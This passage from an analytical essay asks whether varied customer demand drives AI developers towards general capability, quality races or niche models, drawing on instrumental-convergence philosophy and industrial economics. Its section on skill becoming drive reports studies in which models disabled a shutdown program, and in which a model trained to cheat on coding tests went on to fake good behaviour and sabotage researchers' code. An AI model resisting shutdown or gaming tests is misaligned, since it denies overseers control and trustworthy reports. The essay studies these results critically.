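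The same counting works much better for a customer choosing a model. Suppose one model can do only the first of four tasks and another can do the other three. If spending is equal across the tasks and each buyer wants only one, three-quarters of the money goes to the second model. Its range makes it useful to more people but no more likely to act on its own. The customer decides which option to use, whereas the agent in Turner and colleagues' theorem uses its options to serve its own reward.

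How much customers spend on each task matters more than the number of tasks. If the first task attracted 80 per cent of the money, the narrower model would earn more. Programming alone made up nearly half of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, so a developer that specialized in code gave up much less of that market than a count of task categories would suggest.

### Does a useful means get pursued?

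The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. One is that power or resources would help an agent, and the other is that the agent will try to get them. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery. Hoarding resources would likewise delay most of the tasks that customers give a commercial assistant.

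Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires someone has drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. He finds three biases in more complicated choices:

- The agent favours acts that leave less to chance. The spread of an act's possible value to a random agent is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. Acts with a wider spread more often turn out to be the best of several, and also the worst.
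- In many simple cases, the agent favours keeping its present desires, because an agent with different desires would make choices it now dislikes.
- The agent favours choices that allow more choices later. This is the case of the two doors. Three of the four possible plans begin by going right.

These biases can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts that differ in how much they leave to chance are chosen with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The biases also differ from a drive for survival. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because more plans begin with playing.

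In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow writes that plans to seek power are subject to opposing biases. There are more of them, but they also leave more to chance, and he does not know which bias is stronger. When readers objected to his drawing desires at random, he asked which distribution they would use instead. For commercial AI, a natural starting point is what customers ask for, weighted by spending. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, which is how developers hope training will work.

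In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He would like more money, for example, but would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every rival.

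Thorstad's most damaging objection to the power-seeking theorem replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over staying in the world. One could reply that Dreamland's states are too similar to count separately, but then we can no longer predict what an agent will do from the number of states. A count of customers' tasks has the same weakness, since we can divide office work into two tasks or two hundred. Weighting tasks by spending avoids this problem, because dividing a task doesn't change how much people spend on it.

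*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of Bostrom's thesis. It assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and measures the agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the position extends that range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

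Real choices seldom meet these conditions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney shows that many positions then cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects convergence to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and an assistant that sorts invoices has no such chance.

Other philosophers question particular parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*,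 argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and doubts that the existing accounts support dangerous convergence.

All these objections are about what an AI would be driven to do. Planning and gathering information could still be useful to the people who buy AI, and Gallow accepts that some of the means on Bostrom's list would probably be useful to have.

### What a general agent must have learned

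In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one kind of knowledge is necessary for achieving many different goals. They study agents that are given a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either fix a machine by performing several operations in order or find an engineer and report the fault.

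The largest number of steps in a goal is its depth. To count as competent up to depth n, an agent must achieve every goal of that depth or less with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. A world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can recover such a model from its choices alone. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

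√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an action works half the time. An optimal agent that can handle goals of up to 51 steps must have information that gives this probability to within 0.1. For goals of up to 201 steps, the information must be accurate to within 0.05. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the optimal one on these longer goals must still have information accurate to within about 0.07. Even a fairly unreliable agent therefore needs good knowledge of its environment to achieve long goals.

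The proof gives the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For instance, the agent could be asked to try a faulty door 100 times and choose one of two targets, opening it at most 40 times or more than 40 times. A competent agent will pick the target it is more likely to meet. Adjusting the threshold until the agent switches targets reveals roughly how often the door opens.

Rare events are an exception. If something happens 1 per cent of the time, the margin for a 51-step agent is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. The agent could be competent by this definition while acting as if the event were impossible. Customers who judge a model by its everyday performance may therefore not notice that it has not learned about a rare disaster.

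The theorem requires a finite environment that the agent can observe fully and whose rules never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of a file. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims a similar result for agents that observe their environment only partially. Richens and colleagues also show that agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action need no world model.

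The theorem is good support for a shared component of demand among customers who work in the same environment. One firm may want an agent to issue refunds through an online shop's software and another may want it to find unpaid bills there, but an agent that does many such jobs well must know how the software behaves. The theorem does not show that this knowledge would help in a hospital's records system. It also does not show that the agent would have goals of its own, since every goal in the proof comes from outside. A world model is a skill in this sense, although it would also be useful to a system with an instrumental drive.

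### Which of these skills do buyers pay for?

Gathering information has the strongest theoretical case. Tarsney connects it with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off, because the agent can always ignore it. Suppose an agent must choose between two suppliers and is 60 per cent sure which one is £100 cheaper. Checking the prices first saves £100 in the 40 per cent of cases where its guess is wrong, so the check is worth £40 on average. If it costs £1 in tokens and time, nearly any customer would want the agent to make it. If the agent is already certain, or the choice hardly matters, the check wastes £1.

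Recovery from errors becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and cannot correct a mistake, will complete a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 60 per cent. On a 50-step task, the same repairs raise the success rate from 8 to 28 per cent. The calculation is the same for tax returns and travel bookings, provided that a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result.

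The public evidence on what buyers pay for is much better for some skills than for others:

| Skill | Why many buyers would want it | Evidence that they pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A workable order of steps avoids wasted effort | Indirect: use of models' internal reasoning has grown |
| Tool use | The model can search, run code and change records | Strong: requests that call tools reached about half of OpenRouter's tokens |
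| Gathering information | The model acts on fewer wrong guesses | Partial: searches are among the tool calls |
| Recovering from errors | One slip does not ruin the whole job | Indirect: spending goes to leading models where mistakes are serious |
| Keeping to long tasks | The customer need not restart or supervise the work | Indirect: models reread a great deal of stored text |
| Modelling other people | Teaching, selling and fiction depend on it | Weak: role-play is popular but relies on weaker models |

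Borri and colleagues report that agentic requests, in which the model invokes an external tool, grew more slowly as a share of spending than as a share of tokens, because the price of an agentic token fell. Even a request that only looks up one exchange rate counts as agentic, so the growth is better evidence of demand for tool use than of demand for long plans.

Borri and colleagues also track cache reads, in which a model reuses text it has already processed and the provider charges less for it. By April 2026, cache reads had risen to between two-fifths and half of all tokens. Agents on long tasks produce many cache reads, but so does a customer-service program that sends the same ten pages of company policy with every short question. Tokens used for a model's internal reasoning, which often includes planning, rose more slowly than tool calls.

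Borri and colleagues offer only indirect stock-market evidence on skill at dealing with people. They measured how closely companies' share prices moved with growth in AI use, then matched the companies to the jobs people do there. Jobs involving a lot of communication, persuasion and instruction had a more positive link to growth in AI use, while analytical jobs had a more negative one. This may mean that investors expect AI to help firms that depend on communication, persuasion and instruction, but it does not show that anyone chose a model for its skill at dealing with people.

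Buyers usually pay for finished work and cannot see which skill produced it. A company that pays for a repaired program may be rewarding planning, a good search of the documentation, or a second attempt after the first one failed. Paying for the finished job therefore rewards all the skills that contribute to it. This supports the concentration argument, because customers with unrelated jobs can strengthen the same skills without asking for them.

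### Agents or bounded services?

Continued demand for these skills depends partly on how much of the work buyers want to hand over. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outcompete tools that only advise people. His economic argument is that waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive, so a trading program that must ask permission will lose to one that places orders itself.

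Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, so it learns more from the same effort than a tool that relies on people to supply examples. On this view, even a customer who only wants good answers has reason to prefer a system that chooses its own actions.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have very advanced AI without building a single agent that pursues broad goals over long periods. He proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost. Services could even develop new services, so the collection could keep learning to do new things while people decided what it was for.

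Drexler argued that general ability need not come from an agent with open-ended goals, though he did not deny that customers would want some agents. He and Gwern therefore disagree about how much is lost when people divide work into bounded pieces. Gwern would expect competition to remove every handover and approval as an inefficiency. Drexler would expect specialization and clear limits to save enough money and trouble to make up for that loss.

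The growth of tool use supports Gwern's economic argument. Customers now pay for models that act, and Borri and colleagues cite research on the coding program Cursor showing that agents shifted programmers' effort from writing code to supervising it. But programmers still do that supervision, and a paid request that ends when the code passes its tests is a bounded service in Drexler's sense. The average OpenRouter account also uses several models, which fits a collection of services at least as well as one agent that does everything.

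Dividing the work among several services would not remove the need for general knowledge. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to any system that meets its conditions, so a chain of services that could achieve a wide range of long goals in one environment would have to contain an accurate world model, even if no single service did. Varied demand could therefore encourage the same instrumental skills in Drexler's market as in Gwern's, though it might spread them across more products.

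### Does skill turn into drive?

An AI system can learn during training to treat a means as a goal. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had been a useful skill, and the agent kept doing it even when this no longer served its designers' purpose.

Thorstad doubts that this tells us much about modern language models, which learn from a far wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. That shows the model could recognize the problem in a conversation, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do midway through a long task, when the harm was less obvious and nobody had asked about it.

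Experiments in 2025 by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, came closer to that situation. The researchers gave language models a series of simple maths problems and told them to allow the computer to shut them down if a warning appeared. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown program and carried on with the problems.

This could be a drive to survive, or the skill of keeping to a task when instructions conflict. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models they tested complied. Palisade also found that the wording made a large difference, but some models it tested still resisted shutdown under quite explicit instructions. A better test for a survival drive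 would give a model nothing left to finish and see whether it still tried to stay on.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training for a skill can change a model's wider behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage the researchers' code, none of which the training had rewarded directly.

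In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both versions included coding practice, so practice alone cannot explain the wider misbehaviour. The researchers had also deliberately taught the model how to cheat, and sabotage is not the same as a general drive for resources or survival.

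The experiment nevertheless shows how customers' demand for skill could encourage unwanted behaviour. Buyers want code that passes its tests, and developers train models to produce it. If a model can pass the tests without solving the problem, training reinforces cheating as well as programming skill. What else the model learns may depend on how the developer presents the task.

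## Do varied buyers make developers race on quality or spread into niches?

Developers choose which customers to train a model for as well as how to train it. They will race each other if they all try to build the best model for everyone, but each may get its own niche if they design models for different groups of customers. Economists have studied both outcomes in other industries, and their research helps predict when varied demand will lead to one or the other.

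### Two ways for rivals to differ

Horizontal differentiation means that buyers would rank products differently even at equal prices. Suppose two developers sell equally capable agents for a monthly fee. One agent asks permission before every step, and the other never asks. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly between these extremes, and every buyer chooses one of the two. Let the range have length 1, and let a poor match reduce an agent's value to a buyer by £12 a month times the square of the distance between the agent and the buyer's ideal.

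With the agents at opposite ends, each developer can charge £12 above its costs. If both move a quarter of the way towards the middle, the margin falls to £6, because a small price cut now wins more of the rival's customers. If both offer the same agent in the middle, buyers take whichever is cheaper and the margin disappears. If both start at the quarter points and only one moves back to its end, its margin rises to £8.25 and its rival's rises to £9.75. Both earn more than they did at the quarter points.

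This result holds only if developers compete on price. If the price is fixed, as it is for free chat assistants, a developer does better by moving towards its rival, because it keeps the customers behind it and gains some of those between them. The economist Harold Hotelling described a similar pull towards the middle in 1929.

Vertical differentiation means that all buyers would rank the products the same way at equal prices. Suppose model A saves every buyer £10 a month, model B saves £8, and the two cost the same to run. A's developer can charge just under £2 more than B's and still take the whole market. If B's developer improves B to save £11, every customer moves to B, even though A is no worse than before. A's developer must then improve A or leave the market.

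Buyers who agree on which models are better may still differ in how much they will pay for quality. A cheap model can then sell alongside a better one, and a wide quality gap between them softens competition much as distance does in the horizontal case. AI models differ both horizontally and in quality, so the effect of varied demand depends largely on which kind of difference developers can profitably widen by spending more on research.

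### When does research spending escalate?

Some industries that spend heavily on research end up with a few very large firms, while others keep many firms. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), the economist John Sutton presents a theory of when firms escalate spending along one technical path and when they spread it across many.

Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, starts with an industry in which firms do no research and each pays a fixed cost to enter. If buyers spend S in total and N identical firms compete, each firm earns S/N² before subtracting its entry cost. Market growth therefore attracts competitors. With an entry cost of £100 million, a £900 million market has room for three firms, and a market four times as large has room for six.

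Market growth can instead keep newcomers out when firms can raise quality through research. An improvement is worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more on research, and newcomers can't afford to keep up.

Sutton turns this into a minimum for the largest firm's share of sales. He assumes that firms do not pursue loss-making strategies and that some firm will take any profitable opportunity. Suppose a newcomer that spent three times as much on research as the leading firm could earn 60 per cent of the industry's current sales, before paying for that research. Some firm would do so unless the leader already spent at least 20 per cent of industry sales. But the leader cannot spend more than it takes in, so its share of sales must be at least 20 per cent. In general:

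leader's share of sales ≥ α

Here α is the highest return a newcomer can get from outspending the leader on research. It is the largest possible ratio of the newcomer's profit, as a share of industry sales, to the multiple of the leader's research budget it must spend. The bound does not depend on market size, so an industry with a high α stays concentrated however large it grows. In an industry with a low α, enough low-spending rivals can dilute a big spender's profit until outspending them is not worthwhile, as Vahaly explains in a review also titled *Technology and Market Structure*.

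The value of α depends partly on how much research raises what buyers will pay and on how strongly product groups are linked. Groups are strongly linked if buyers readily substitute one for another, or if research for one improves products in the others.

Sheldon illustrates the bound with an example in which each firm follows a single research path. The parameter σ measures how readily buyers substitute between paths, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Research costs rise as quality to the power β, so doubling quality costs 8 times as much if β is 3 and 64 times as much if β is 6. For any β above 2, the largest firm's share in a very large market is at least

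1 / [1 + ((β − 2)/2)(2/σ − 1)]

| Substitution between paths (σ) | Minimum share if β = 3 | Minimum share if β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3% |

Sutton's example of escalation is colour film. Photographers compared rival films on much the same qualities, such as faithful colour and fine grain, so a firm that improved those qualities could take customers from all the others. Kodak and Fuji spent heavily on research, and few competitors could keep up. His example of proliferation is the flowmeter, which measures how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe. An electromagnetic flowmeter works only with fluids that conduct electricity, so a better one is no use to a customer who needs to measure oil. Flowmeter makers also spend heavily on research, but on many separate designs, and the industry has stayed fragmented.

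A shared technology or a shared standard of quality can cause escalation even where tastes vary. Bakker's *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* applies the theory to early cinema. European producers at times supplied half the American market in the 1900s, but by 1920 their films had virtually disappeared from it. Bakker attributes this to costs that escalated while the American market was growing fast, which left eight companies dominating international production and distribution. Audiences presumably differed in their taste for comedies and westerns, but this variety did not protect the smaller producers.

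### Which kind of industry is AI?

Two of Sutton's conditions point towards escalation in AI. First, research raises what at least some customers will pay, since spending on coding agents goes mainly to expensive leading models. Second, research for one use often helps with others, because a larger training run raises most test scores at once. This spillover is weaker for unusual tasks such as logic puzzles.

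Substitution between uses looks low, since a customer who needs a translation can't use a computer program instead. In Sheldon's example, low substitution would favour many small firms. But each firm in that example follows one path, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model for every use. A developer that improves its model for programmers may therefore also become more competitive in translation.

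Nobody can observe α directly, so Sutton uses the largest product group's share of industry sales as a rough guide to how separate the research paths are. Among industries that spend heavily on research, concentration should rise with this share. For AI, the share depends on what counts as a product. If each use is a separate product, programming is the largest, with nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. If general-purpose models count as one product, the share is close to 100 per cent.

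The difficulty reflects a more general limit of the theory. In *Technological concentrations*, Wang and von Tunzelmann call the theory a landmark on the concentration of firms in specific products, but say that explaining the concentration of technologies, and of firms at large, needs further work. This limit is relevant to AI because AI firms use one technology to make many products.

Four US laboratories receive nearly all the spending on Vercel's service, which is consistent with a race on quality. But as *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* points out, Sutton derives his minimum level of concentration for an industry that firms can enter freely. Few firms can obtain the chips, staff and capital to train a leading model, and those obstacles could produce the same concentration without any race on quality.

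### One product for everyone, or several?

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models producers who choose both what kind of product to make and how good to make it. The paper is about makers of films and songs for services such as Netflix and Spotify, but the mathematics requires only users with tastes and producers with costs.

As in the earlier model of buyers, an arrow represents each user's tastes. Each producer chooses an arrow for its product, with the direction representing genre and the length representing quality. A user's value for a product is the dot product of the two arrows, which grows with quality and shrinks as the angle between them widens. The service shows each user the product they value most. A producer earns one unit for each user it wins and pays a one-off cost equal to its product's quality raised to the power β.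 Higher quality helps win every user, but a genre that suits one group better may suit another less.

Suppose two groups have tastes at right angles, such as programmers and people who want to write fiction. A specialized product that gives one group a value of 1 has length 1 and costs 1, so serving both groups with specialized products costs 2. A general product that gives both groups a value of 1 has length √2, or about 1.41, and costs 2^(β/2). That is 1.41 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 2.83 if β is 3, so the general product is cheaper than two specialized ones only when β is below 2.

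Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that 2 is indeed the threshold for tastes at right angles. For two equal groups whose tastes lie at an angle θ, producers specialize when β exceeds

2 / (1 − cos θ)

| Angle between the groups' tastes | Producers specialize if β exceeds |
|---|---|
| 90° | 2 |
| 60° | 4 |
| 45° | 6.8 |
| 30° | 14.9 |

In the earlier vector model, this threshold is 2(1 + a²) for two typical buyers, where a is the strength of the shared component relative to individual taste. An a of 0.3 raises it only from 2 to about 2.2, so slight agreement between two buyers does little to stop producers from specializing. For more than two groups, Jagadeesan and colleagues give a value of β above which producers are certain to specialize. With 100 buyers and an a of 0.3, that value is about 3.9, compared with 2 if the buyers have nothing in common. A shared component may therefore matter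 more in a larger market, although producers might specialize at values of β well below that limit.

The threshold also depends on how the costs of different qualities combine. If a producer pays only for its product's strongest quality and can raise the others to that level for free, it never has reason to specialize, however steeply costs rise. This resembles Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves performance on every task. If the costs are instead added together and then raised to the power β, as they might be in a "contingent" world of separate abilities, producers whose users have entirely separate tastes specialize whenever β exceeds 1.

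Even in this simple model, competition pushes producers to outdo each other on quality. No producer can settle on a fixed product, because a rival could copy it, improve it slightly and take all its users, so producers vary their products unpredictably. If they all make the same genre, competition reduces their expected profit to zero. If they specialize, they can earn a profit because fewer of them compete in each genre.

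Adding competitors can lower the quality of the best product. According to a formula derived by Jagadeesan and colleagues, with one user and β equal to 2, the best product's average quality is 0.80 with two producers, 0.75 with three, and 0.67 with very many. Each producer is less likely to win in a crowded market, so it invests less.

The model leaves out prices and allows each producer only one product, whereas AI developers sell several models. It also assumes that no user dislikes a quality that another user wants. Nobody has measured β for AI. Ruan and colleagues found that models' general scores rose with the logarithm of training computation, so each equal gain requires multiplying computation by the same factor. If buyers valued every such gain equally, costs would eventually rise faster than any fixed power of quality, and developers would have growing reason to specialize unless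 one ability underlay the rest. If buyers value later gains more, perhaps because an AI model can then finish a whole job, that point could come much later.

### A general model with many adapters

Developers can also leave specialization to other firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study a generalist that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it to one field. The two first agree on how to divide the revenue, and each pays its own costs. The generalist then decides how good to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

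For example, suppose that revenue equals the model's final performance. Raising general performance by x costs the generalist x², but raising performance by x through adaptation costs the specialist only x²/4, because it knows its field. If the generalist keeps all the revenue, the specialist does nothing and the generalist makes a profit of 0.25. If the generalist keeps 60 per cent, it invests less itself, but the specialist's contribution raises the generalist's profit to 0.57, and the specialist earns 0.28. The generalist would therefore choose to share revenue even if it could dictate the terms.

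Laufer and colleagues find that potential specialists fall into three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, for example by training it on thousands of annotated X-rays. Free-riders sell it as it is, as when a firm puts its own logo on a standard chatbot. Abstainers do not bring it to their field. For a broad class of costs and revenues, one can predict a firm's group from how costs and revenue change with the first small investment.

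In this arrangement, varied demand can make the generalist invest more. If ten fields in the example above each brought the generalist the same revenue from general performance, an improvement would earn it ten times as much as with one field. It would then raise general performance ten times as far, even though this would cost a hundred times as much. The fields could need entirely different adaptations, but each would add to the generalist's incentive only if it benefited from the same general improvement.

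### What became of specialized models

General models mostly overtook early models built for particular industries. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on financial documents and general text. Later that year researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several financial tests, though not all. In medicine, Microsoft researchers used carefully designed prompts to get GPT-4 to outperform Google's specialized Med-PaLM 2 on questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. These tests didn't measure sales, but the results weakened the case for paying to train a separate model from scratch.

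Coding models show a similar change. DeepSeek Coder 33B and the general-purpose Yi-34B, open-weight models of nearly the same size, both came out on 2 November 2023. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index, DeepSeek Coder scores 96 and Yi-34B scores 117. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, had the highest score of any model on the same index. Evidently, OpenAI had either improved much else while trying to please programmers or started from a very strong general model.

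The index is a poor guide to how well the early coding models wrote code. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. The scores do show how narrow those models were, and that coding models no longer have to be narrow.

Much of the specialization now happens within developers' own product lines. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, which score 161, 159 and 156 on the index. They differ mainly vertically, since most buyers would choose Sol if all three had the same price and speed. Luna, the weakest, has almost the same score as GPT-5.3 Codex, which took the lead five months earlier. Customers who choose the cheapest version therefore benefit from competition for the lead after a short delay.

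TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview with Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics, helps explain why developers sell tiers instead of a separate product for each profession. Smolin and his co-authors assume that the value users get from tokens grows in a predictable way. Under that assumption, lawyers, students and programmers differ, for pricing purposes, only in their overall demand for computing capacity, so a seller can offer a few budgets and let customers choose. Anthropic's plans, for example, run from $20 to $200 a month and give paying users access to the same family of models, with different amounts of use.

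Smolin's simplification works for setting prices, but two users with the same token budget may still want opposite behaviour from a model. He expects cheap open models to attract users who place a low value on AI, while those who value it highly stay with premium models. Developers of closed models would then cut prices for users in between. The resulting market would have several levels of quality rather than a separate model for every taste.

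Developers also restrict who can use their models. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta as available through hosted access but not to other companies' software. Such limits let a developer compete for prestige, or use a model internally, without offering it to every customer who would pay.

### Seven weeks at the top

If developers mainly compete on a single scale of quality, the lead should change hands as they overtake one another. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

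Epoch AI's newer table, which runs into August 2026, also shows 17 changes of the top model, the last in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The lead moved between companies in only nine of these changes. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. Going by release dates, OpenAI had the top model for about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic for about 15 per cent, and Google for about 5 per cent. Counting model changes therefore makes the contest for first place look closer than it was.

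Google's two leads lasted only 16 and 23 days before OpenAI took the top place back. Developers take months to train a leading model, so OpenAI must have begun work on the models that overtook Google's before it could see Google's results, presumably because it expected rivals to improve. It may have brought their release forward in response, or they may have been due anyway.

Many of the changes are also too small to measure reliably. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, so a typical seven-week lead corresponds to a gain of about two points. The 90 per cent confidence range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is almost six points wide. Epoch's newer table puts Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, 162.5 to 161.7, but an earlier table had it behind, 161.0 to 161.3. A customer choosing between them would learn more from trying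 both than from comparing these scores.

The steady rise is better evidence of a race than the number of changes at the top. It is more than twice as fast as the rise of 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. But the rise alone does not prove that rivalry caused it, because new methods and larger computers might have produced much of it even with one dominant developer.

Followers also catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In Sutton's terms, a short lead gives the leader less time to recover what it spent, which lowers the return from outspending rivals. But the leader also has to keep spending to stay ahead.

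### Do customers cause the race?

Customers pay for at least part of the race on quality, since their spending favours leading models where mistakes are serious. But most tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 went to models some way below the best, and a two-point gain on a general index would hardly decide an insurer's choice of supplier. Other motives could explain why developers compete so hard to have the best model.

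Investors let a laboratory spend money before customers provide it. Developers charge other software companies a simple price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. TSE reports that Smolin sees this as a sign that they put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. That strategy needs financing, and the investors who provide it are presumably betting on future customers, so their influence is not entirely separate from demand. But it weakens the influence of present customers, because a laboratory with enough capital can pursue an ability that few people buy today.

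Prestige matters most when a difference is visible in a ranking but not in use. First place brings press coverage and may help a laboratory recruit researchers. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, which few users would notice in their work. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer a stronger version, since it reserves its advanced reasoning for a $200 subscription. The same release could serve both purposes, so counting releases cannot separate prestige from commercial motives.

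Some laboratories also want AI to automate AI research, which makes them customers for their own models. Their demand is far less varied than the public's, because they want models that can code well, run sound experiments and keep working on a problem for a long time. If a better model speeds up work on its successor, each gain makes the next one easier. This feedback loop is closer to self-play than ordinary sales are, and it could continue even if outside customers were satisfied with their current models.

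This motive is hard to distinguish from commercial demand, because outside customers also spend heavily on coding. Abilities with few buyers are better evidence. Hardly anyone needs a model to prove new theorems, but OpenAI's models have tended to do well on very hard maths, and Google DeepMind built its co-mathematician without releasing it. That suggests aims beyond current sales, although the laboratories may also expect skill at maths to carry over to work that customers pay for. The clearest sign of this motive would be a laboratory keeping its most capable model for its own research while customers were offering to pay for it.

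Some leaders of these laboratories called in 2026 for a slower pace, but they could want this and still race. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, but a laboratory that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. If this is roughly their situation, the pressure comes from the customers, investment or research a rival would gain.

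Public statements are weak evidence of what the laboratories would prefer. An established company may support limits that make it harder for newcomers to catch up, or may call for restraint because it doubts anyone will agree. A costly decision, such as holding back a finished model that customers want, would be stronger evidence.

A joint slowdown would also test how much customers matter. If every leading developer stopped releasing better models, buyers would have nothing better to switch to, and the developers would lose few sales at first. But Sutton's theory predicts that somebody will take a profitable opportunity. If the makers of open-weight models kept improving at their present pace, they would catch up in about four months, though it might take longer if part of their progress comes from copying the leaders. Customers could then move to any developer that released a better model.

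## Which traits besides capability would a mixed market reward?

Customers who move to a better model also get whatever comes with it, such as a lower price, a warmer manner or a habit of acting without asking. Three questions help to predict which of these traits a mixed market will encourage:

- Do buyers agree on the trait's sign, meaning whether they want more of it or less? Agreed demands add up, while opposed demands cancel or the group that spends more gets its way.
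- Can buyers observe it? If not, their choices can affect it only through correlated traits.
- Who bears the cost? A buyer has little reason to avoid a trait that harms only other people.

Suppose an online shop uses AI to write advertisements, and the AI invents a feature for a phone case. The false claim earns the shop an extra £100 of profit a month and costs shoppers £300. The shop gains from using the dishonest model unless refunds or fines cost it at least a third of what shoppers lose.

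| Trait | Do buyers agree on its sign? | Can they observe it? | Who bears the cost? | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | Yes | Yes, on the bill | The developer, or the buyer if quality suffers | Strongly towards cheaper models |
| Speed | Yes, at equal quality | Yes, at once | The developer, which needs more chips | Towards faster models |
| Reliability | Yes | Partly, since rare failures stay hidden | The buyer and the buyer's own customers | Towards fewer common failures |
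| Persuasiveness | Sellers and campaigners want it | Yes, in sales or votes | The audience, if the message misleads | Upwards in advertising and politics |
| Flattery | No, and people may reward it while disliking the idea | Poorly, since it resembles a good answer | The user and people close to them | Upwards in consumer apps |
| Apparent confidence | Most prefer a clear answer | They see the tone, but seldom whether the model has earned it | Anyone who acts on a wrong answer | Upwards where nobody checks |
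| Political slant | No | Poorly, if they share it | Readers and the public | Towards each user's own views |
| Strictness of refusals | No | Yes, when a model refuses them | Refused users if too strict, outsiders if too lax | Towards different settings for different buyers |
| Acting beyond authorised scope | Mostly unwanted, though some like initiative | Often late or never | The buyer or outsiders | Against overreach that visibly harms the buyer |

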